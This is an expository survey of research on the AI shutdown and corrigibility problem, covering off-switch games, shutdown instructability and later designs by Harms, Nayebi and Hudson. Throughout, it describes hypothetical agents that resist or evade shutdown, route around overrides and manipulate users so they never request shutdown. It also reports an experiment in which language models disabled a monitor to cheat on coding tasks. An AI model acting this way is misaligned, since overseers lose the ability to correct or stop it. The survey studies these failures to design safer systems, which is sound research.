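They also considered a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, but wrongly stops one worth 50 less than 1% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

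Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people don't overrule it at random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if they did.

Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler a big red off switch. Designers also can't get unlimited deference by making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot's value to the human peaks when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

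The normal distribution and the formula for π are convenient but arbitrary. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, managed without either. They treated a fallible person as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and found that five numbers are enough to compare the robot's options. These are the probability p that the action is good, its average value g if good and −b if bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

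p × r₊ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × b

The published theorem has r₋ where the proof correctly has 1 − r₋. In the running example, deferring beats acting if the losses the human prevents, 4r₋, exceed the gains the human blocks, 6 × (1 − r₊). The robot therefore still defers to a cautious human who stops every bad action and half the good ones, since 4 is more than 3, but not to one who stops everything, since 4 is less than 6.

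### Obedience and value

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the game to a series of orders. At each step a human orders an action, and the robot follows the order or does something else. The human's utility depends on weighted features of the outcome. The robot doesn't know the weights but can infer them from the orders.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is not, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, which had ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were right. Less rational humans eventually gained more from such a robot, but the gains took longer because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

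This result favours disobedience only if the robot's model of the human is right. Misspecification is an error, unknown to the agent, in its built-in model of rewards, people or the world. A small example in the paper shows how misspecification can make a robot ignore people. Three actions have two features each, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the human's weights on the two features add up to a positive number, the third action is best, and if the sum is negative, the first is. No pair of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others. If the human orders it anyway, perhaps because of something the robot's model leaves out, the robot will never comply, which is worrying if the middle action is to stop.

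In the simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than robots that only followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than those that only followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended erring towards a more complex model.

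They also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. After each, it checks whether it would have chosen to obey based on that order alone. A robot that uses the weights under which the order is most probable should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. Robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

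### Carey's faulty robots

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) built a series of games around one programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which, and the human tells the robot what to do. In 10% of robots, however, a programmer got a sign wrong, so the reward function has +54 in place of −50.

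A faulty robot is uncertain about its goal, as the theory recommends, and it learns from the human's order. But it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human says. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be (0.95 × 2) − 2.5 = −0.6, so the human loses on average under any policy.

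Carey then let the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the damage. The faulty robot ignores this order too, since it expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. Hard-coding the robot to shut down when told helps, because the human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

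This works only until the faulty robot, which knows about the override, finds a path that avoids the place where the override operates. A large reward for shutting down draws the faulty robot back, but it also draws the working robots, so no work gets done. Carey also tried a naive form of utility indifference, which rewards the robot for shutting down with as much as it would have expected to receive from that point on. The override then works if the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct path, but the robot takes the detour if it yields slightly more, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else. Holtman's car-factory agent later behaved in the same way.

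Carey matched the failures to the desiderata of Soares and colleagues:

| What the designer provides | What the faulty robot does | Average payoff | Desideratum violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shutdown order | Ignores it | Loss | Obey the button |
| A hard-coded override | Shuts down | 0.9 | None |
| An override, but with a way round it | Goes round | Loss | Don't prevent a press; build only obedient successors |
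| A large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as do working robots | 0 | Don't cause a press |
| Compensation, with a costly detour | Shuts down | 0.9 | None |
| Compensation, with a profitable detour | Goes round | Loss | Don't prevent a press; build only obedient successors |

The desideratum about successors appears because taking the detour is like the robot replacing itself with a version that has no shutdown button.

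These games are consistent with the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues. Both theorems average over the robot's beliefs, and they guarantee the human a good result only if those beliefs are sound. Carey identified the hidden assumption as a correct posterior, meaning that the robot has the right probabilities after taking the human's orders into account. The faulty robot can't reach this posterior because it assigns zero probability to the true reward function.

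The problem would disappear if each robot knew about the 10% chance of a sign error and couldn't tell whether it had one. If a human told it that the risky action was the bad one, it would value that action at (0.9 × −50) + (0.1 × 54) = −39.6, and obey. But this works only for errors that somebody thought of in advance. Carey argued that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which is computationally infeasible, and that the test for missing features covers only some kinds of error. Because a shutdown button is meant for when all other precautions have failed, Carey wanted a guarantee that depends on something smaller, such as one verified module, rather than on all the robot's beliefs being correct.

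### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objected that a robot which defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned enough. He called this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that can foresee that point has a reason to resist shutdown before reaching it.

Suppose the human in the running example errs 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 5. The robot could instead disable its switch, study the human until it knows U, and then decide for itself. That is worth 6 minus any utility lost by studying, so it beats deferring if the loss is less than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in their conclusion. The switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable it, learn what it needs and then choose.

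If the robot learns what people want, they lose little when it stops deferring. Yudkowsky worries about a robot that learns the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post by Scott Alexander, illustrates this with an AI that considers three possibilities equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a horrified programmer reaches for the off switch, so the AI rules out blue paperclips. It could guess between the other two, with a 50% chance of being right, or make half of each and get half the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they want, which might be worth more than half by the AI's measure. Shutdown therefore looks better than either of those options. But the AI can also resist, find out whether people prefer red paperclips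 or yellow staples, and make only the one they prefer, which by its measure achieves nearly all the possible value.

Alexander's post includes replies from Russell, whose research group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and answers from Yudkowsky. Russell objected that such an AI is certain of something false, which could only happen if its designers gave it a prior (its initial probabilities) that ruled out everything except office supplies. He added that if the prior excludes the truth but includes something very close to it, people might still get 99.9% of what a perfect AI would give them, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

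Russell also pointed out that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action. By the theorem, the AI should propose it and let the human decide, unless the AI already knows what the human will say. Russell saw no problem with continued observation if it is guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the AI has a reason to ask.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops asking once it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thought that any learning rule people knew how to write down would leave the AI's final estimate far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but this AI still wouldn't let anyone switch it off or edit the rule, so corrigibility would remain unsolved.

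Russell's use of the theorem requires the human's decision to depend on U as the robot understands it. The programmer lunges for the switch because she doesn't want paperclips or staples, but the AI gives this explanation no probability. Once it has resolved the uncertainty its prior allows, it learns nothing about U from another lunge and has no reason to wait for her decision. Russell is therefore right when the robot's prior gives the truth some probability, but Yudkowsky is right otherwise. Alexander likewise saw the crux as whether the AI can end up with a mistaken idea of human utility that nobody can correct.

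### More than one round

The original game also ends after one decision, so a robot that switches off gives up no later rewards. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but the second might be good and 99 rounds remain. It therefore stays on, does nothing for a round, and then proposes the second action.

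Freedman and Gleave fixed this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" or "shut down". A rational human would say "wait" if another action were worth proposing, so the robot can now infer from an order to shut down that none is. This fix requires the human to know the value of actions that the robot hasn't yet proposed.

Asking may also lower the payoff. In the running example, deferring is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot will ask as long as asking lowers the payoff by less than 4. If it were 99% sure the action was good, deferring would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.8, so it would stop asking if asking lowered the payoff by more than 0.1.

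Freedman and Gleave noted that most of the disobedient robots in their examples only paused or waited for more information, which might be safe enough. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A commenter on the post argued that they should have concentrated on misspecification, because a robot copes well with irrational people as long as it knows exactly how they are irrational. The reply agreed that this was a severe problem and said that eliminating errors in a robot's model of people seemed impossible without simulating human minds.

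### What the human doesn't know

A robot can also have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human when its own model is correct. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player information that the other lacks. In its File Deletion Game, an AI assistant has code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

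| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The person again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so asking about modern code is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75, which is the best the pair can do. An assistant that shares the person's goal exactly will therefore sometimes bypass the off switch.

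In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues made this an explicit condition and proved, more generally, that the robot can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, even if the human is ignorant of much else. They also proved that the robot never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own.

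The condition also suggests that letting the assistant tell the person everything it has observed would fix the problem. In the File Deletion Game, one message giving the type of code is enough. The person then allows only the two combinations with payoffs of +3 and +5, so the average payoff overall is 2, and the assistant can always ask.

Partial remedies can backfire, though. In another version of the game, the system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two new types:

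| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask. The person agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and to ask about type B, which the person now refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the better-informed person gets asked less often. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when the assistant knew less, and cases where allowing the assistant one extra message changed it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

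The assistant bypasses the person only when doing so raises the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues argued that this still matters because a payoff function may leave out some things people care about, possibly including staying in control. They left open whether games like these are common in practice.

### Neth's objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Neth (2025), uses one of Russell's examples to show how little error the theorem allows. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice approves 60% of the time and then gains 30 on average.

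If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob then books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. With his earlier, less confident estimate, he would have gone on asking until ε reached about 31%.

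Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared deferring with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Neth pointed out that deferring differs from receiving information because Rob also has to do what Alice says. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. Rob still thinks there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8, and Rob would be happy to hear Alice's answer but would book the hotel anyway.

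An agent may also have reason to avoid the information itself. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility, but designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case or doesn't commit to precise probabilities. Both kinds of agent sometimes turn down free information, the first kind because the information might be misleading. The theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and any physical machine can malfunction, so a sophisticated agent would have some doubt. Neth argued that even the slightest such doubt makes it rational to refuse information in some situation.

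A defender could say that a robot with good reason to distrust an answer *should* ignore it, as with the toddler in the car. Neth accepted this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot uncertain because people can't write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. If misleading answers are possible, whether Rob defers depends on that prior. In Neth's more serious example, a confident Rob might, without asking, carry out a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

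Neth concluded that proving an AI will always defer requires strong assumptions about the AI, which may not be true of real machines. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but they don't guarantee that the AI will always defer.

### New conditions or a refutation

Each of these games violates an assumption of the theorem but leaves its central inequality intact. The usual response has been what Lakatos called lemma-incorporation, which makes the violated assumption an explicit condition of the theorem. In the clearest example, Garber and colleagues replaced the unstated assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows with a weaker condition, and their theorem covers games that the original didn't. Designers can work towards meeting that condition by building better ways for an AI to report what it has seen. They can also make its questions quicker and easier to answer,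 and measure how often people answer wrongly.

Designers have no comparable way to check that a robot's prior leaves room for what people really want. The theorem holds if this is stated as a condition, but it then guarantees deference mainly from robots whose designers got the hardest part right. Carey, Yudkowsky and Neth reached this objection through different arguments. It counts against the approach as a last line of defence, but less against using uncertainty as one part of a safe design. Russell prefers a prior that rules out very little, which fits simulations by Milli and colleagues in which robots erred towards obedience when their models of human preferences had too many features.

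Later work still gives uncertainty a role but makes weaker claims for it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. When the human's rationality is limited, the paper shows that uncertainty is necessary for deference, but not that it is sufficient. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a requirement that shutdown commands take strict priority over every other task. Its "non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so no amount of ordinary work could make up for disobeying a shutdown command. The robot in the 2016 game needed no such rule because its designers expected it to work out for itself that obeying was worthwhile.

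## New definitions of what shutdown requires, 2023–2025

By 2023, small games had shown that every major proposal for the shutdown problem failed or needed qualification. The proposals were hard to compare because each had its own model and its own test of success. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) put several of them into one framework and wrote a new list of requirements. Over the next few years, Max Harms, Aran Nayebi and Rubi Hudson each proposed a design that treated the five desiderata of 2015 differently. Those desiderata required an agent to obey a press of the shutdown button, not prevent a press, not cause one, build only successors that obey, and otherwise do its normal work.

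### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are the agent's decisions, the utility, and whatever else affects the outcome. An arrow into a decision comes from something the agent observes before deciding, and an arrow into any other node comes from something that helps determine it. If every non-decision node has a formula and every chance event has a probability, anyone can calculate the results of a given policy.

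The main example in Carey and Everitt is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. Half its users value the conversation and half would be better off without it. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user. The user then asks it to continue or to shut down, and the chatbot chooses whether to keep running. In the example's diagram, arrows lead from the manipulation to the request, from the request to the chatbot's second choice, and from that choice to the shutdown and the user's utility. Arrows also lead from the user's values to the request and the utility.

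Users ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite. Keeping the chatbot running is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't. Shutting it down is worth 0.

The diagram also precisely defines an intervention, which sets a node's value directly and leaves the nodes before it unchanged. In the coin game, an unpressed button is evidence that the coin landed heads, but setting the button to "not pressed" by intervention gives no information about the coin.

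### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If an intervention sets the request to "shut down", the agent and all its subagents certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
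- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero.

The chatbot always meets the third condition, since shutting it down is worth exactly 0. Its possible policies differ on the other two:

| The chatbot's policy | User's average utility | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate and obey | −0.5 | Yes | No |
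| Manipulate and do the opposite of the request | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Leave the user alone and always continue | 0 | No | Yes |

A chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them keeps talking to exactly the users who dislike it, because it has tricked them into asking for more. A chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they request gives every user what they want. Its users count as vigilant because none of them ever needs a shutdown, but the chatbot would keep running if someone did ask for one.

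The third condition, caution, rules out agents that satisfy the first two by making themselves indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's ventilators, so that letting it continue is worth −3 and shutting it down is worth −10. A vigilant human leaves it running, and the agent would obey if asked to stop, so it meets the first two conditions. It fails caution because shutting it down would do harm.

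An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. The proof has two cases for each thing the human might observe before making the request. If continuing is at least as good as shutting down, the human loses nothing when the agent continues. If continuing is worse, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

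### What vigilance replaces

Under the informal 2015 definition, an agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Making this precise would probably require a formal theory of intent. Vigilance depends only on whether people ask for shutdown when they should, so a tester doesn't need to see inside the agent. An agent that lies, makes threats or withholds information fails the vigilance condition if this stops people from asking for shutdown when they should.

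Other kinds of manipulation remain possible. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. As long as its work does more good than harm, a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. An agent may also manipulate people into *being* vigilant, or frighten them into asking for shutdown more often than necessary.

The new definition drops the ban on the agent causing its shutdown button to be pressed. It also no longer requires the agent to do its normal work, since an agent that always shuts down meets all three conditions if shutting down does no harm. It keeps obedience and extends it to successors, because the agent doesn't count as shut down until its subagents have stopped too. Vigilance is a new kind of requirement because it depends on the human as well as the agent. A chatbot that meets it with an attentive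 user may fail with a careless one.

The chatbot that reverses manipulated requests serves its users well, but Carey and Everitt show why obedience still matters by changing what the user wants. If the user cares only about being obeyed, with obedience worth 1 and disobedience worth −1, the reversing chatbot averages −1 because it disobeys every time. A chatbot that always shuts down averages 0. Alexander Turner had proposed in 2020 that a good agent should not obstruct people in this way, whatever they turn out to want. *Human Control* proves that, for changes of mind that leave people vigilant, an agent meets this standard if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

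### How the older designs fail the new test

In one of the counterexamples to earlier designs, half the users want the system off. Manipulation keeps half of those users from shutting it down, and it also happens to improve the agent's normal work slightly, so an agent that keeps running scores 1.1 if it manipulates and 1 if it is honest. Running is worth 1 to users who want it and −4 to users who don't. An honest, obedient agent is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to users on average, while a manipulative one is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × −4) = −0.5.

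In this game, an agent built with utility indifference manipulates people because doing so yields a utility of 1.1 rather than 1. It has no incentive to affect the button and obeys any request it receives, so it satisfies the 2015 bans on incentives to cause or prevent a press. However, people who needed to press the button still fail to press it. The game gives a good reason to require vigilance, since it shows a harm that the 2015 criteria permit.

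Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fails in the same game. It implements the repair that Soares and colleagues had suggested. The agent scores each action by what would happen if an intervention set the button to "not pressed", then adds a shutdown score for what would happen if an intervention set it to "pressed". On the building site, software that halts would score 100 + 0, and software that carries on would score 100.1 − 1,000,000, so this agent installs the halting feature that the 2015 agent left out. But it still manipulates people for the extra 0.1, because the interventions fix the button's state and the score therefore ignores how manipulation affects their request.

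Robots that learn preferences, like the one in the off-switch game, fail in a different way. In one example, a user is equally likely to want any of three things, one of which is shutdown. Manipulating the user gives the robot a small bonus but scrambles the user's answer. The robot believes it can unscramble the answer, so it expects an average utility slightly above 2/3 and manipulates the user. If it is wrong about how the answer was scrambled, it averages −2/3. A robot that obeys without manipulating the user gets 2/3 either way.

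Carey and Everitt proved that both kinds of indifference do work under certain conditions, chiefly that an agent indifferent to the request will in fact leave people vigilant. This is lemma-incorporation, since it states an assumption that the designs had relied on implicitly. Their own algorithm maximises an ordinary reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. It is sound almost by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They admit that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

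### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thought the problem was having a list at all. *0. CAST* (2024), the introduction to a series of his essays, proposes an agent with corrigibility as its "singular target". According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms (2025), a separate goal such as curing cancer creates drives that work against corrigibility, so combining the two is fragile. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) apply the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it.

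This agent would deliver parcels only because its principal had told it to, and would stop for the same reason. Harms drops the fifth desideratum, which also removes its conflict with the fourth, since the agent has no normal utility that a successor's halting feature could reduce. No single game prompted the change. Harms compares building corrigibility from separate desiderata to growing an animal's organs one by one and stitching them together. The organs keep dying, but that is little evidence about whether a whole animal could live.

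The idea needs an account of what it means to control a person. In one of Harms's toy problems, a person walks around a grid planting flags while a robot works on the same grid. The person might want to use any tile next, so no fixed rule about where to stand will keep the robot out of the way, and it has to guess where the person is going. But a robot that never moves leaves the person no worse off than an idle machine would. Harms came to treat manipulation as roughly the opposite of empowerment, and used an agent that does nothing as the baseline.

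Another toy problem shows how power can be calculated. Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the others 17.75% of the time, which is worth 44.5 to her on average. If her orders were based on randomly chosen values instead, her meals would be worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3 ≈ 13.3 on average. Her power is the difference, about 31. If her servants never made mistakes, her power would be about 57.

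Suppose the servants read Alice's face and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders. She eats pizza every day, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. Her power is also zero if somebody forces her to order pizza regardless of what she values.

Maximising the principal's power would still allow the servants to brainwash her if that made her more powerful. Harms therefore multiplied the increase in power by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar her values are to what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Harms called this adjustment crude. It penalises an agent for teaching its principal philosophy, and might lead it to undo any change of mind it had caused. An agent that gives equal weight to its principal at every future time might refuse to shut down, because the principal would then lack a useful servant at later times.

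*0. CAST* claimed that the measure solved the shutdown problem better than any other proposal Harms had seen, but warned that it almost certainly failed to capture what Harms meant by corrigibility. In 2025, while working on a toy problem at another researcher's request, Harms found that the measure was much worse than *0. CAST* had suggested.

A smaller version of Alice's dinner shows the fault. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer pizza or cake. Her favourite is worth 1, the other food 0, and garbage −10. To avoid crediting servants for mind-reading, the measure treats the values they read on her face as drawn independently of the values behind her order. It equals what her meal is worth minus what it would have been worth if her order had matched the values on her face, with both judged by the values behind her actual order.

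- Obedient servants score 0 when the two sets of values are the same, since both meals are then the same, and 1 − 0 = 1 when they differ. The average is 0.5.
- Malicious servants obey when her order and her face disagree, and serve garbage when they agree. They also score 0 when the values are the same. When the values differ, they score 1 − (−10) = 11, because the meal being subtracted is garbage. The average is 5.5.

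The measure therefore favours the malicious servants. A real queen's order usually matches her face, so she would get garbage nearly every night. Harms concluded that an agent maximising the measure would ruin the universe, and kept the formula only as a warning.

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the right target, though according to the interview's summary he calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow AI development. He had already suggested training on well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour instead of using an equation. That proposal is less vulnerable to this kind of counterexample only because, without a formula, it no longer makes a claim precise enough for a small game to refute.

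### Nayebi's ranked terms

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), kept all five desiderata and added truthfulness and low impact. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, which reward it for

1. proposing an action and waiting for approval;
2. leaving the off switch as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing;
3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding irreversible changes;
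5. doing its task.

The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while the first term has a weight of 400. That term is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts on its own or switches itself off. Acting without approval therefore scores 800 points lower than waiting, and doing the task better can add at most 20.

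In the original off-switch game, a robot might stop deferring to the human if it had a bad prior or the human was fallible. Nayebi's agent always waits for the human, whatever it believes. Nayebi designed it in response to the partially observable version of the game, in which an assistant that shares a person's goal sometimes does better by not asking. In the File Deletion Game, Nayebi's agent would always ask, which lowers the average payoff unless the agent can tell the person which type of code it has.

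The second term penalises *any* change in the chance that the switch works, so an agent loses points for repairing a broken switch, even though it should do so under the informal definition of 2015.

Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result, since people may approve bad actions. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, and that the design secures both in a single round, assuming vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt had required the agent to ensure vigilance rather than leaving it as an assumption.

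Another theorem covers games of several rounds, in which the agent may learn its five terms imperfectly, plan imperfectly and create new agents. It sets an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit is proportional to the agent's error, but it grows quickly with the number of rounds. The agent multiplies the value of each later round by a discount factor γ, so breaking a rule late in the game barely lowers its total score, and a slightly imperfect planner may break one then.

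The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed a multiple of the sum of all the weights. Because the weights are ranked, this is possible only if γ is below 0.1, so a reward one round away must count for less than a tenth as much as a reward now. Even with γ at 0.1, the limit on the chance of failure is 111 times higher over three rounds than over one, and 11,111 times higher over five. An error that allows a one-in-a-million chance of failure in one round would allow about a 1% chance over five. The theorem extends the single-round proof, but it guarantees little for an agent that plans far ahead.

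It also assumes that every new agent inherits the same five terms, which satisfies the fourth desideratum by stipulation. In Lakatos's terms, this is exception-barring, because the assumption excludes the building-site game without explaining why the agent would choose obedient successors.

Nayebi then asked what happens if a hacker rewrites the agent, and proved that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). For example, someone could build an agent that runs an arbitrary program and disables its off switch if the program stops. A program that could always predict whether such agents will disable their switches could also solve the halting problem. This rules out a universal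 test, but people can still prove things about particular agents. Nayebi also showed that a randomised algorithm can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### Hudson's transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts from a maze like the off-switch gridworld. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse shutdown, the agent takes a detour to disable the signal. If the designer rewards it for accepting shutdown, it seeks out shutdown requests. A fixed shutdown reward produced the same two failures in 2015.

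Hudson's remedy first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests. The designer then replaces the agent's goal with a new one. Under the new goal, an action's score is the value it would have had under the old goal *if the agent had refused*, plus a small bonus, δ, if the agent accepts. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses an action, and the new goal gives no weight to anything that happens afterward.

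With the payoffs from the off-switch gridworld and a δ of 1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 38 | 38 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 38 | 39 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. The coin-and-arm trick doesn't work on it either. It values the arm as if it would refuse the arm's signal and still get 0 for tails, so it gains nothing by building the arm.

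Hudson says the transformation meets the first three desiderata and the fifth, and that it covers changes of goal as well as shutdown. The precise requirement is that the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through approved channels. The agent therefore plans as if nobody will ever stop it, as the 2015 agent did. Hudson acknowledges that the agent might disable a button if doing so had no downside, so designers have to make tampering at least slightly worse for the agent than leaving the button alone. Holtman had reached the same conclusion in his car factory example.

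The guarantee that the transformation doesn't reduce performance depends on the assumption that two agents that take the same action cause the same results, even if their goals differ. Holtman's earlier work had given reason to doubt this, because its self-sabotage device, which inspected the agent's reward function, violated a similar assumption. Hudson expects real violations to be mostly helpful, since people are likely to cooperate more with an agent they can correct.

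In Hudson's version of the maze experiment, the transformed goal usually produced the intended behaviour, while standard training, extra rewards for updates and a hard-coded rule to accept them almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed that they intended to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but the rate fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected, since the method doesn't change the original task. The test shows that models can act on a description of the goal, which is easier than acquiring the goal through training.

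Hudson's proposal needs an extension to cover successor agents. The agent gains the ability to refuse updates to any agents it creates, so that it loses nothing by making them correctable, and it receives a penalty for creating agents that aren't. The penalty is larger than the difference between its best and worst possible results, so it would outweigh the 0.1 that the 2015 agent saved by leaving out the halting feature. But the proof assumes that the designer has a list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Writing control software for a bulldozer isn't on that list, so the agent on the building site would still leave out the halting feature.

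## General theorems and agents with incomplete preferences, 2023–2026

A counterexample game tests one design, and if that design fails, its designer can propose another. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) set out to prove results about all agents that meet certain conditions, whatever their design. Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how a rational agent would choose. Thornley presented shutdown as an engineering puzzle for them and urged them to also study how we want artificial agents to choose.

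Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, had also submitted a long proposal to the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest that announced its winners in 2023. The proposal was to solve the shutdown problem by giving agents incomplete preferences. Carey responded to the announcement by recommending shutdown instructability as a better target than corrigibility.

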